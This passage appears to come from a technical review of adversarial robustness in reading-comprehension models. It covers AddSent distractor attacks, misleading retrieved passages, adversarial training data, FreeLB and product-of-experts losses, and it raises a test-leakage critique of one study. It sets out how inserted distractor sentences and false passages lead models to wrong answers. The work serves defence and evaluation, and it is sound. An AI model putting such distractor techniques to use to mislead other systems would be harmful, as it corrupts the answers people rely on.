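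Another training example that determined the second weight would remove the error. If this is why robust training lowers accuracy, more data should help. Raghunathan and colleagues found support for this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They also tested a method that needs no more human labels. An ordinarily trained model labels extra images, and the robust model learns from those labels too. They proved that this method removes the loss of accuracy in their linear setting. On CIFAR-10, it gave lower error than adversarial training alone, both with and without an attack.

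However, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more. Their results therefore conflict with those of Raghunathan and colleagues on whether more data reduces the loss of standard accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) is closer to Raghunathan and colleagues' view. It attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

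### Which assumptions carry over to text

In these studies, an attacker can make many tiny numerical changes that people would barely notice, while AddSent adds a whole sentence. Jia and Liang point out that attacks on images usually exploit oversensitivity, whereas theirs exploits overstability. This difference limits how much the remedy favoured by Yang and colleagues, making a model's output change slowly as its input changes, can help. A question answering model's output must change sharply when a single changed name or date alters the meaning.

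Class separation does not carry over easily to question answering either. A sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago and one about Tadakatsu moving there can differ by only a couple of words yet answer different questions. The classes might be well separated on some measure of meaning, but a developer would first need that measure.

The construction by Tsipras and colleagues applies in part to SQuAD. Word overlap with the question helps a model answer ordinary questions, but an attacker can exploit it. Their numerical limit does not apply, because their attack makes an input look exactly like an ordinary example with the opposite label, while AddSent leaves the original paragraph and its evidence for the right answer in place. People lose only 3.4 F1 points when the distractor is chosen at random, which suggests that resisting it need not reduce accuracy much.

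Tsipras and colleagues answer this kind of argument by suggesting that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using cues that people ignore, and that a robust model would have to give those cues up. *ELECTRA* (2020), the paper that introduced the ELECTRA models, reports that the largest one scored 94.9 F1 on the SQuAD development set, where the reported human score is 91.2. If the model's lead came entirely from such cues, giving them up might lower its score by around four points. But a later estimate puts human performance at around 95, which would mean the model had no lead.

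The limited-data explanation is the easiest to apply to question answering, because it requires only that the altered examples keep their correct answers, which AddSent's human filter is meant to ensure. But the proof covers only linear regression, so for question answering it gives a reason to try more data or a better pretrained model but doesn't guarantee that either will work.

### Effective robustness

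A model with a higher standard score can be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. In question answering, however, standard scores and scores on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data tend to rise together. A new method can therefore do better on unfamiliar questions simply because it produces a better model overall.

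Effective robustness separates these two effects. To measure it, draw a scatter plot in which each point is a model, with its standard score on the horizontal axis and its out-of-distribution score on the vertical axis. Fit a trend line to a large set of ordinary models. Then

effective robustness = out-of-distribution score − the score that the trend line predicts from the standard score

Suppose models that score 90 on SQuAD typically score 60 on other datasets. A model that scores 90 on SQuAD and 64 on the others has an effective robustness of 4 points. A model that scores 93 and 64 would have none if the trend predicts 64 at 93. The trend is usually close to a straight line when both scores are plotted on a logit scale, which replaces a score s, written as a fraction, with log(s / (1 − s)). On this scale, the step from 90 to 95 is almost as large as the step from 80 to 90.

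### More than 350 models on sixteen datasets

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, drew this plot for over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the in-distribution test. The other 15 datasets included news stories, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, film plots and medical articles. The trend line came from fully fine-tuned models, which are pretrained models with all their parameters updated by further training on SQuAD.

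Most models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Models that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on the others too, and fine-tuned models stayed close to this trend whatever their architecture. Models trained with RXF or FreeLB, two methods meant to improve robustness, followed the same trend, as did models trained with methods that update only a small share of the parameters. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, two older families of language models, effective robustness (how far a model scores above the trend) did not correlate strongly with size.

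The exceptions were models with less training on SQuAD. Models were well above the line when used zero-shot, with no solved examples, or with in-context learning, where a model reads one or more solved examples in its input and its parameters do not change. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be the worse choice. The best SQuAD model scored about the same as the best in-context model on the other datasets and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A user who switched to the in-context model would gain nothing on average and would lose accuracy on questions like SQuAD's. These models date from 2022 or earlier. The study has only one training run for most of them, although repeated runs of one model gave similar results.

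All 15 of these shifts are natural, meaning that the questions come from different sources and nobody altered existing examples to make a model fail. The study therefore cannot show how RXF or FreeLB would perform against AddSent. Among models with similar standard scores, adversarial scores can also vary more than scores under natural shifts. Eight of the models tested by Jia and Liang scored between 78 and 82 on ordinary questions, but their AddSent scores ranged from 34.2 to 46.6. Even on adversarial tests, a higher score may come from a better model overall rather than a more robust one. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its best AddSent score largely to the model's high score on normal questions.

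### The claim that size removes the trade-off

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh address the adversarial case directly. They trained two sizes of ELECTRA, with 14 million and 110 million parameters, on a mixture of about 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. They report these exact match scores:

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| Small, 80–20 mixture | 62.85 | 66.57 |
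| Base, ordinary | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| Base, 80–20 mixture | 89.97 | 88.43 |

The small model gained 12.6 points on AddSent but lost 15.3 on SQuAD. The base model gained 19.5 points on AddSent and 4.5 on SQuAD. Adding a training objective that penalised the model for preferring a wrong name or date of the same type as the answer brought the base model to 90.73 on SQuAD and 89.89 on AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacked capacity and that a sufficiently large model avoids the trade-off.

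If that were right, a buyer could avoid the loss of standard accuracy with a model that is still tiny by current standards. But the paper is a university course project, and it reports that limited computing power restricted the number of training runs. A more serious concern is possible test leakage, meaning that the training data may include test questions or close copies of them.

### Signs of leakage

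AddSent adds distractors to SQuAD development questions, and Jia and Liang used 1,000 of these questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent examples and broke down the small model's results on 3,560, so both sets must include multiple versions of some questions. Since 1,779 is almost exactly half of 3,560, they may have kept the other half for testing, but they do not describe separating training from test examples.

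Even a random half-and-half split would leave close copies of the same example in both the training and test sets. If a question has four versions, each equally likely to go into training or testing, a version in the test set has a seven-in-eight chance that at least one of the others is in training. All four share a paragraph, a question and a correct answer, so a model that has memorized the answer can ignore a new distractor without learning to resist distractors in general.

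The SQuAD score raises a similar doubt. The paper reports 10,570 SQuAD examples in one training mixture, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set on which it tests its models. The training set is about eight times as large, so a sample from it would match that number only by coincidence. The match could also be a reporting error, since the paper elsewhere gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture.

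The scores also look unusual. *ELECTRA* reports 84.5 exact match on the SQuAD development set for the base model, close to the 85.46 that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh got with ordinary training. The mixture raised their score to 89.97, above the 89.7 of the largest ELECTRA model, which has three times as many parameters. Yet the mixture seems to have contained only about an eighth as many SQuAD questions as the full training set. The AddSent examples alone would not explain the rise, because they cover at most 1,000 of the 10,570 development questions (9.5%), and the base model already answered about 85% of such questions correctly. Memorising the answers to the rest would add only about 1.4 points.

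None of this proves that leakage occurred, and leakage would only partly explain the small model's results. If the mixture contained the SQuAD test questions, the small model should have improved on them too, unless it lacked the capacity to memorise them. Its 15-point loss may have come from seeing far fewer ordinary examples rather than from becoming more robust.

The same problem may affect the other mixtures. When trained on equal shares of ordinary and adversarial examples, the small model scored only 44.87 on SQuAD and 45.62 on AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute this to limited capacity, but with 1,779 adversarial examples and no repeats, such a mixture would contain at most 3,558 examples. The paper also counts 2,089 errors by the small baseline on AddSent. If these come from the 3,560 examples, the model answered 41.3% correctly, not the reported 53.99%.

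### How to check

Anyone with the training files and the trained models could test for leakage as follows:

1. Compare question identifiers, or the questions and paragraphs themselves, between the training and test files. Ignore the added sentence when comparing AddSent examples.
2. Split the data by original Wikipedia article before creating any distractors, so that all versions of a question, and all questions about a paragraph, stay on the same side.
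3. Test the existing models on newly collected questions of the same kind. Awadalla and colleagues found that models score about the same on SQuAD and on New-Wiki, a later set of 7,938 questions also based on Wikipedia. A model that had memorised SQuAD's development questions should score noticeably lower on New-Wiki.
4. Retrain both sizes on the clean split, with the same number of ordinary examples in every run, and repeat each run several times.

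If the base model still gained on both tests after the last step, that would be good evidence that increasing model size removes the loss of standard accuracy for this attack. It would not show that the model resists other attacks, since the training and test distractors both came from AddSent.

The results with ordinary training are easier to trust because they do not depend on the mixture. Moving from the small model to the base model raised the SQuAD score by 7.3 points and the AddSent score by 14.9. This narrowed the robustness gap from 24.2 to 16.6 points but did not close it.

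### Current language models

The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have few published AddSent scores, if any. Such scores would also be hard to interpret, because SQuAD and AddSent have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. The nearest recent evidence comes from tests of retrieved text. *Sieve and Sage* compared answers to the same questions with and without distracting passages, and accuracy was lower with them across its datasets. The comparison did not vary model size, so it cannot show whether a stronger model would lose less accuracy.

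Suzgun and colleagues' news questions come closer to testing strong models, though the false details were in the question rather than in distractors added to the text. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both scored at least 88% on the ordinary questions, but their scores on the altered ones differed by 27 points, so a high score on ordinary questions did not guarantee a high score under attack.

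## Training on adversarial examples

A developer can try to make an existing model more robust by training it on examples like those it gets wrong. This method, adversarial data augmentation, has four steps:

1. Generate hard examples with a program, or pay people to write them, and check that the intended answers are still correct.
2. Decide what share of the training data these examples should make up.
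3. Train one model on the mixture and a control model on ordinary data alone.
4. Test both models on unaltered questions, on the attack used in training, and on a held-out attack, meaning a kind of attack that played no part in building or training the model.

Testing on unaltered questions measures the loss in standard accuracy. Testing on an attack left out of training is also necessary, because a model can do well on a familiar attack just by learning to recognise it.

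### BiDAF retrained on AddSent

Jia and Liang tried this method on BiDAF. Paying crowdworkers to edit distractors for the whole SQuAD training set would have cost too much, so they used the program's raw sentences, one for each training example. They trained one BiDAF model on the altered and original examples together and a control model on the originals alone. The F1 scores were:

| Test | Original data only | With AddSent examples |
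|---|---|---|
| Unaltered SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

On the first two tests, the method appears to improve adversarial robustness with little loss of standard accuracy. The AddSent score doubled, and the 0.7-point drop on SQuAD is too small to measure reliably with about 1,000 questions.

The modified test, AddSentMod, puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. These changes don't make the distractor more convincing to a human reader, but they reduced the gain from 35.6 points to 4.9.

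Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. These shortcuts worked in training because every altered example ended with a distractor and AddSent reused the same few fake answers. A model that always ignored the last sentence would miss every ordinary question answered there, so the small loss on SQuAD suggests that the model combined position with other signs of a distractor, such as a close resemblance to the question.

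### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, changed the training examples so that these shortcuts would fail. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also picks each fake answer at random from the real SQuAD answers of the same type, so a question about a person might get any person's name from the training set.

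Random placement works because it barely changes where answers usually appear. When a program always appends the distractor, the answer is never in the last sentence of an altered paragraph. Wang and Bansal counted the position of the answer's sentence from both ends of the paragraph and found that random insertion left both distributions nearly the same as in the original data, so position gave the model no new clue.

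The tested model was an extended version of BiDAF that ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data. The test sets differ in where the distractor goes, and AddSentMod also changes the fake answers. The scores are F1, and each adversarial score uses the model's worst result across several versions of each question.

| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent (end) | Distractor at front | Random place | AddSentMod |
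|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

These results separate the two shortcuts that Jia and Liang had changed together. For the model trained on AddSent, moving the distractor to the front lowered the score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore the more important shortcut. A model trained with the distractor always at the front had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.81 F1 with the distractor at the front and 60.22 with it at the end.

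Training on AddSentDiverse lowered the model's SQuAD score by 1.2 points. The model also scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent than the AddSent-trained model, presumably because the AddSent-trained model could still use its shortcuts there. Someone who compared the two only on AddSent would have chosen the AddSent-trained model, which scored 30 points lower on AddSentMod.

Wang and Bansal then eliminated most of the remaining loss in standard accuracy. They used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to mark whether each word in the question or paragraph had a synonym or antonym in the other text. With these marks and AddSentDiverse training, the model scored 84.49 on SQuAD, within 0.2 points of the original model, and 78.91 on AddSent. Without adversarial training, the marks made little difference, and the model scored 44.60 on AddSent. Wang and Bansal suggest that ordinary SQuAD has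 too few misleading examples to teach a model to use the marks.

This result may not carry over to other attacks. AddSent uses WordNet to find the antonyms it puts into its distractors, so the new marks directly identify some of the words the attack changed. AddSentMod is also not a held-out attack for a model trained on AddSentDiverse, because the training already varied both position and fake answers. All four adversarial tests build a distractor by changing words in the question. The experiment shows that varied training data prevents two particular shortcuts, but not that the model can resist a different kind of attack.

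### Questions written to beat a live model

People can find weaknesses that a template-based program would miss. For *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote questions about SQuAD paragraphs and highlighted the answers, and a model immediately gave its own answer to each question. A question went into the dataset only if it beat the model, meaning that the two answers overlapped by no more than 40% F1. Otherwise, the worker tried again.

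The study had workers write questions to fool three models of increasing strength: BiDAF (77.5 F1 on SQuAD), BERT (90.3) and RoBERTa (93.6). They produced 12,000 questions against each model, or 36,000 in total, at a cost of about $27,000. Their attempts succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF but only 44.0% of the time against RoBERTa.

Questions in the RoBERTa set also repeated less of the passage's wording. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged two words, compared with three in SQuAD. The questions were therefore harder to answer by matching words between the question and the passage, a shortcut that earlier studies had found in SQuAD.

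Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions of a single kind and then on mixtures with the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa's F1 scores were:

| Training data | SQuAD | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |
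| All 87,599 SQuAD questions | 86.3 | 26.7 |
| All SQuAD plus the RoBERTa set | 86.5 | 45.9 |
| All SQuAD plus all three sets | 86.9 | 52.7 |

The SQuAD scores are lower than the 93.6 above because this comparison accepted only one reference answer per question.

Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones lowered its SQuAD score by 3 to 11 points, and the drop was larger when the questions had been written to fool a stronger model. Adding the adversarial questions to SQuAD did not lower the score. Most of the apparent tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in the first four rows therefore comes from leaving ordinary questions out of the training data.

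Faulty questions may also explain some of the decline across those rows. Other workers could confirm the answer to 88% of the checked questions written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed the rest from the development and test sets. They did not check the training questions in the same way, so the training set written against RoBERTa may have contained more faulty questions.

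BiDAF, the weakest model, gained much less. After training on 10,000 questions written against it, it scored 11.6 F1 on new questions of that kind and only 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Adding all three adversarial sets to the full SQuAD data did no harm, but it raised BiDAF's score on the questions written against it only from 21.3 to 27.0. BERT and RoBERTa improved far more after training on the same questions, which fits the view that a better pretrained model loses less standard accuracy when trained for robustness.

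Whether a question fools a particular copy of a model depends partly on chance. RoBERTa scored 5.9 F1 on test questions that workers had written to beat it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same SQuAD data with different random settings, the new copies averaged 26.7. Evaluations of adversarial training should use 26.7 as the baseline, because retraining alone raises the score by about 21 points.

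### A randomized comparison

Different groups of workers wrote the SQuAD and *Beat the AI* questions, so a difference between the two datasets may not be due to the live model. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by assigning question writers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers received $0.75 for five questions, and those in the two adversarial groups earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled the model.

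The 741 writers produced more than 150,000 questions. The study, including its pilots, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. For example, if two of five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the "fooled" set received those two, the "random" set received two of the five chosen at random, and the standard set received two questions about the same passage from the group that had no model. For BERT, each of the three sets had about 11,300 questions. Comparing the fooled set with the random set separates the effect of writing against a model from the effect of keeping only the model's failures.

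The table shows RoBERTa's exact match scores when each set was added to 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. The first test is in-distribution, the next column averages the three sets from *Beat the AI*, and the last averages twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on how well question answering models generalise. Both averages are calculated from the published scores.

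| Added to the original data | Natural Questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Standard questions | 73.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Random adversarial questions | 72.8 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 72.6 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on the fooled set of adversarial questions instead of the standard set lowered the MRQA average by 5.5 points. The loss was about 10 points on NewsQA and 8 on SQuAD, which is an out-of-distribution test for these models. The in-distribution scores were all within a point of each other, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss.

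Almost all of that loss comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. The random set gave the same gain on the adversarial tests and lowered the MRQA average by only 0.7 points compared with the standard set. BERT lost about 6 points with the fooled set and 2 with the random set. Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly, as *Beat the AI* did, may therefore waste money and make the resulting model worse on unfamiliar data.

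Models scored higher on DROP, an MRQA dataset that requires numerical and other discrete reasoning, after training on the adversarial sets, which makes it a large exception to these averages. Without the original data, RoBERTa scored 34.1 on DROP after training on the fooled set and 24.4 after training on the standard set, but it did worse with the fooled set on the other eleven datasets. DROP's question writers had also worked against a model, so this gain resembles the gains on the *Beat the AI* sets. Excluding DROP, the random set's average loss rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is still far smaller than the fooled set's.

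The published results for ELECTRA are harder to use because, with the fooled set added to the original data, its exact match scores are identical to BERT's on ten of the twelve MRQA datasets. This is presumably a copying error.

The writers' choice of questions may explain the loss. The standard development set had 148 questions beginning with "when" and 220 beginning with "who", while the development set that fooled BERT had 50 and 159. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid asking about them. A model trained on the resulting questions gets fewer examples of question types that are common elsewhere.

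These studies don't establish what share of the training data should be adversarial. Altered examples made up 20% of Wang and Bansal's data. The share was 10–26% when Bartolo and colleagues added their sets to SQuAD, and about a third in the table above. These shares can't be usefully compared because the experiments differ in too many other ways. The ELECTRA experiment did vary the share, but it is hard to interpret because it shows signs of leakage. A developer would have to try several shares on the same data.

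### Machine-written adversarial questions

Because human-written adversarial questions are expensive, a later project used the *Beat the AI* questions to train a program that writes more of them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes the process:

1. One model marks stretches of a Wikipedia passage that could be answers.
2. A second model, trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the human adversarial questions, writes a question for each.
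3. Six question answering models try to answer it. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is.
4. If fewer do but at least two of the six agree on an answer, that answer becomes the new label. Otherwise the program discards the question.

Step 3 alone would throw out many of the hardest questions, because they are meant to be difficult for the models. Relabelling keeps more of them, but risks accepting a wrong answer when two models make the same mistake. In tests, it worked better than discarding every question on which the models disagreed.

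This process produced 314,811 questions from SQuAD's training passages. RoBERTa was trained first on these and then on the human-written SQuAD and adversarial questions. A second version also used 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. In the table, the fooling rate is the share of people's questions that fooled the model in a new contest, averaged over writers so that prolific ones do not dominate. The other columns show F1 scores.

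| Training data | SQuAD | Questions written against RoBERTa | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human adversarial questions | 90.2 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, after synthetic questions | 94.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, after the larger synthetic set | 94.3 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Synthetic questions do not appear to have lowered the standard score on SQuAD, and they appear to have improved the other scores. The reported four-point rise on SQuAD may be misleading because the baseline of 90.4 looks weak. Bartolo and colleagues had already reported 93.6 for a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD alone.

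The new contest is better evidence of robustness than the fixed adversarial set because its question writers could look for weaknesses in the model they were testing. The project assigned them to the four models at random without telling them which one they had. An expert checked every question that a model seemed to answer incorrectly.

A model's score on a fixed adversarial set can be a poor guide to how often people will fool it. Training on human adversarial questions doubled the score on the fixed set but reduced the fooling rate by only 3 points. Adding synthetic questions then raised that score by just 5 points but halved the fooling rate.

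The synthetic questions improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The paper reports no significant loss on the other three, which is fair for the smaller synthetic set. With the larger set, however, the score on TriviaQA was 5.3 F1 lower than with training on human-written questions alone. A developer whose users ask trivia questions should test for this loss before using the larger set.

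Experts could still often fool a model from this project. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) report writing 100 questions to fool it, and the testing platform marked 45 as successful before any outside check. This rate is not directly comparable with the fooling rates above, because the three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, could skip unpromising passages and spent far longer on each question. When one of them worked alone, each success took almost 26 minutes on average.

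Their account also shows how a scoring rule can distort such data. The platform used the same 40% overlap rule as *Beat the AI*. When asked what a producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". Without the "a", the correct answer has six words, and the model gave four of them. That is an F1 of 0.8, so the platform counted the wrong answer as right.

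Romero Diaz and colleagues found that the model preferred short answers and began to exploit that preference. One question asked for the "full location" of a television plot because the model tended to leave out part of a long answer. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use. Training on such questions could teach a model to handle the contest better without helping its ordinary users.

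### Twenty rounds instead of one

In the studies above, the writers faced a fixed model. Developers can also retrain the model after each round, so that writers have to look for new weaknesses as the old ones are fixed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues did this for twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Their task was not question answering but natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Models can exploit shortcuts such as word overlap in both tasks.

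The study used only ten passages to make twenty rounds affordable. One group of writers worked without a model, a second wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote against one that was trained on each round's statements before the next round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and other workers checked the labels. The final test used about 1,000 statements that experts wrote about the same passages without a model, so its design did not favour either kind of adversarial data.

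Training on ordinary statements gave the best accuracy after each of the first four rounds. Adversarial statements did better in the long run. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the third group's statements reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which must therefore have scored about 79%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the late gain to variety. The third group's statements had a wider vocabulary, were less alike and contained fewer clues that gave away the label. A model that saw the statement without the passage could guess the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary data but 69.7% for the third group's. Small sets of such statements may be too difficult and varied to learn from, which would explain why training on ordinary data worked better at first.

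The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, another relative of BERT, which scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements and 85.8% after training on the third group's. RoBERTa may therefore have benefited partly because the data targeted its own weaknesses.

After twenty rounds, the models from all three groups scored about the same on two inference tests with other passages as the RoBERTa model had before any of this training. Many rounds therefore seem to improve a model's coverage of the material it trains on, but not its performance elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues' single round also gave no clear benefit on unfamiliar data, and in their study keeping only the successful questions made performance worse.

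An adversarial statement costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it takes longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial statements better value, since accuracy soon levelled off when models were trained on ordinary ones. That argument applies to a developer who can afford many rounds, but the study's results suggest that ordinary data is the better choice on a small budget.

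### Distracting passages in retrieved text

Developers can apply the same method to language models that answer from retrieved documents, by adding bad passages to the training examples and rewarding the model for still giving the correct answer. The experiments above used older and much smaller models, mostly ones that copy a span from the text. They cannot show how much standard accuracy a current language model would lose, but they do suggest how such training could go wrong.

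If the bad passage always comes last during training, the model may learn to ignore the last passage, much as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence. Varying the order of the passages, and the number and sources of the bad ones, would make this shortcut harder to learn. The bad passages must also be plausible enough to mislead the model. Irrelevance alone had little effect in *EXCISE*, so passages picked at random from other questions might be of little use in training.

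Different kinds of bad passages also call for different behaviour. A model should ignore an irrelevant passage, but when two relevant passages conflict, it has to choose which one to rely on. If the only relevant passage is false, the model can answer correctly only by using facts stored in its weights. Training on one of these cases may not prepare the model for the others, so a developer could use one as the held-out attack.

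Training on false passages can also make a model stop using retrieved text altogether. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly from memory, 80 with accurate passages and 30 with false ones, and that after training it answers 45 with accurate passages and 44 with false ones. Its robustness gap has shrunk from 50 points to 1, but it has lost 35 points of standard accuracy and almost all the benefit of retrieval.

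To detect whether training on bad passages has made a model worse at using accurate ones, a developer should test it with accurate passages on questions that it cannot answer without them, such as questions about recent events. Comparing it with a control model trained for equally long on accurate passages alone would show whether any loss comes from the bad passages or from the extra training. Filtering out bad passages before the model reads them avoids retraining, but it can remove useful passages too.

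## Training objectives that discourage shortcuts

A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a training loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Adversarial data augmentation adds harder questions without changing this loss. Developers can instead change the loss so that relying on a shortcut does less to reduce it. This requires no new questions, but most such methods work only if the developer can name the shortcut in advance.

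### Small changes to word embeddings

Embedding-level adversarial training needs no named shortcut. A neural model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, and this method makes small, harmful changes to those numbers during training. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

Here X is the embeddings of one training example, y is its correct answer, f is the model, θ is the model's parameters and L is the training loss. The inner maximization searches for the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low despite these changes.

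Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* approximates it in one step. The method computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and sets δ = εg / ‖g‖. It then trains BERT on the original and the altered embeddings together.

This raised the standard SQuAD score from 91.4 to 92.2 F1 for the large version of BERT and from 88.7 to 90.2 for the base version. The paper's best model, which also learned from unlabelled questions, reached 92.4 on SQuAD. It scored 63.5 on AddSent and 72.5 on AddOneSent, compared with 61.0 and 71.1 for ordinary BERT.

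The size of these gains supports the paper's view that its AddSent score mainly reflects a better model overall. The gap to a perfect score shrank by about 12% on SQuAD but only 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent. KAR, a model that uses WordNet, scored nine points lower on SQuAD but only 3.4 points lower on AddSent.

Embedding noise does not teach a model to reject distractors. It leaves the paragraph's words and their order unchanged, adds no misleading sentence, and keeps the correct answer the same, so the model learns that small changes in the embeddings should not affect its output. This addresses oversensitivity, but AddSent exploits overstability, and resisting it requires a model to distinguish "Champ Bowl" from "Super Bowl."

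The noise seems to help mainly with unfamiliar vocabulary. The gain on SQuAD 2.0 was 2.2 points for examples in which more than 5% of the words were rare, and 0.9 points for those with the fewest rare words. The paper suggests that training had left the embeddings of rare words poorly adjusted and that the noise improves them.

### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, search for the harmful change in several steps and use every step for training:

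1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the loss, and record its gradient with respect to the parameters.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and scale it back if it exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times in all, then update the parameters once with the average of the recorded gradients.

Adversarial training often lowers the standard accuracy of image classifiers, but FreeLB slightly raised accuracy on text. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easier ARC science questions and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the harder ones. The harder set has only 2,590 questions, including those for training, so that gain amounts to fewer than 25 questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB gained 1.25 points on the development set over the RoBERTa model that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves. On the test set, it scored 72.2%, compared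 with the published RoBERTa result of 72.1%.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by how much small changes to the embeddings could raise the loss. FreeLB reduced this increase, but they did not test it on distractors. Awadalla and colleagues found that FreeLB added no effective robustness on unfamiliar datasets.

FreeLB also requires more computation, since each update takes K passes through the model instead of one. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry to a competition on formal logic, FreeLB achieved the same ranking score as an objective that also rewards consistent predictions but needs less computation. The entry therefore used that objective for its larger model.

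### Product of experts

A developer who knows the shortcut can design the loss to target it. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model, which has access to the shortcut and little else. They then train the main model in combination with the bias-only model, but use only the main model at test time.

Suppose the main model gives a candidate answer probability p and the bias-only model gives it probability b. The combined probability is

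p̂ = p × b / (the sum of p × b over all candidates)

This combination is a product of experts, equivalent to softmax(log p + log b). Training computes the loss from p̂ instead of p and updates only the main model's parameters.

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and a bias-only model prefers the sentence that shares the most words with the question. If the question is easy, the bias-only model might give the right answer a probability of 0.95. An undecided main model gives each candidate 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.475 for the right answer and 0.025 for the wrong one. These products sum to 0.5, so the combined probability of the right answer is 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95.

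With the usual loss, −log p̂, the push towards the right answer is 1 − p̂, compared with 1 − p in ordinary training. The table gives the probability of the right answer in three cases, and then the push under each kind of training.

| Case | Main model | Bias-only model | Combined | Ordinary push | Product push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, main model undecided | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
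| Easy question, main model wrong | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Hard question, main model undecided | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The method discourages the shortcut by pushing the model almost twice as strongly as ordinary training does on the hard question, where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

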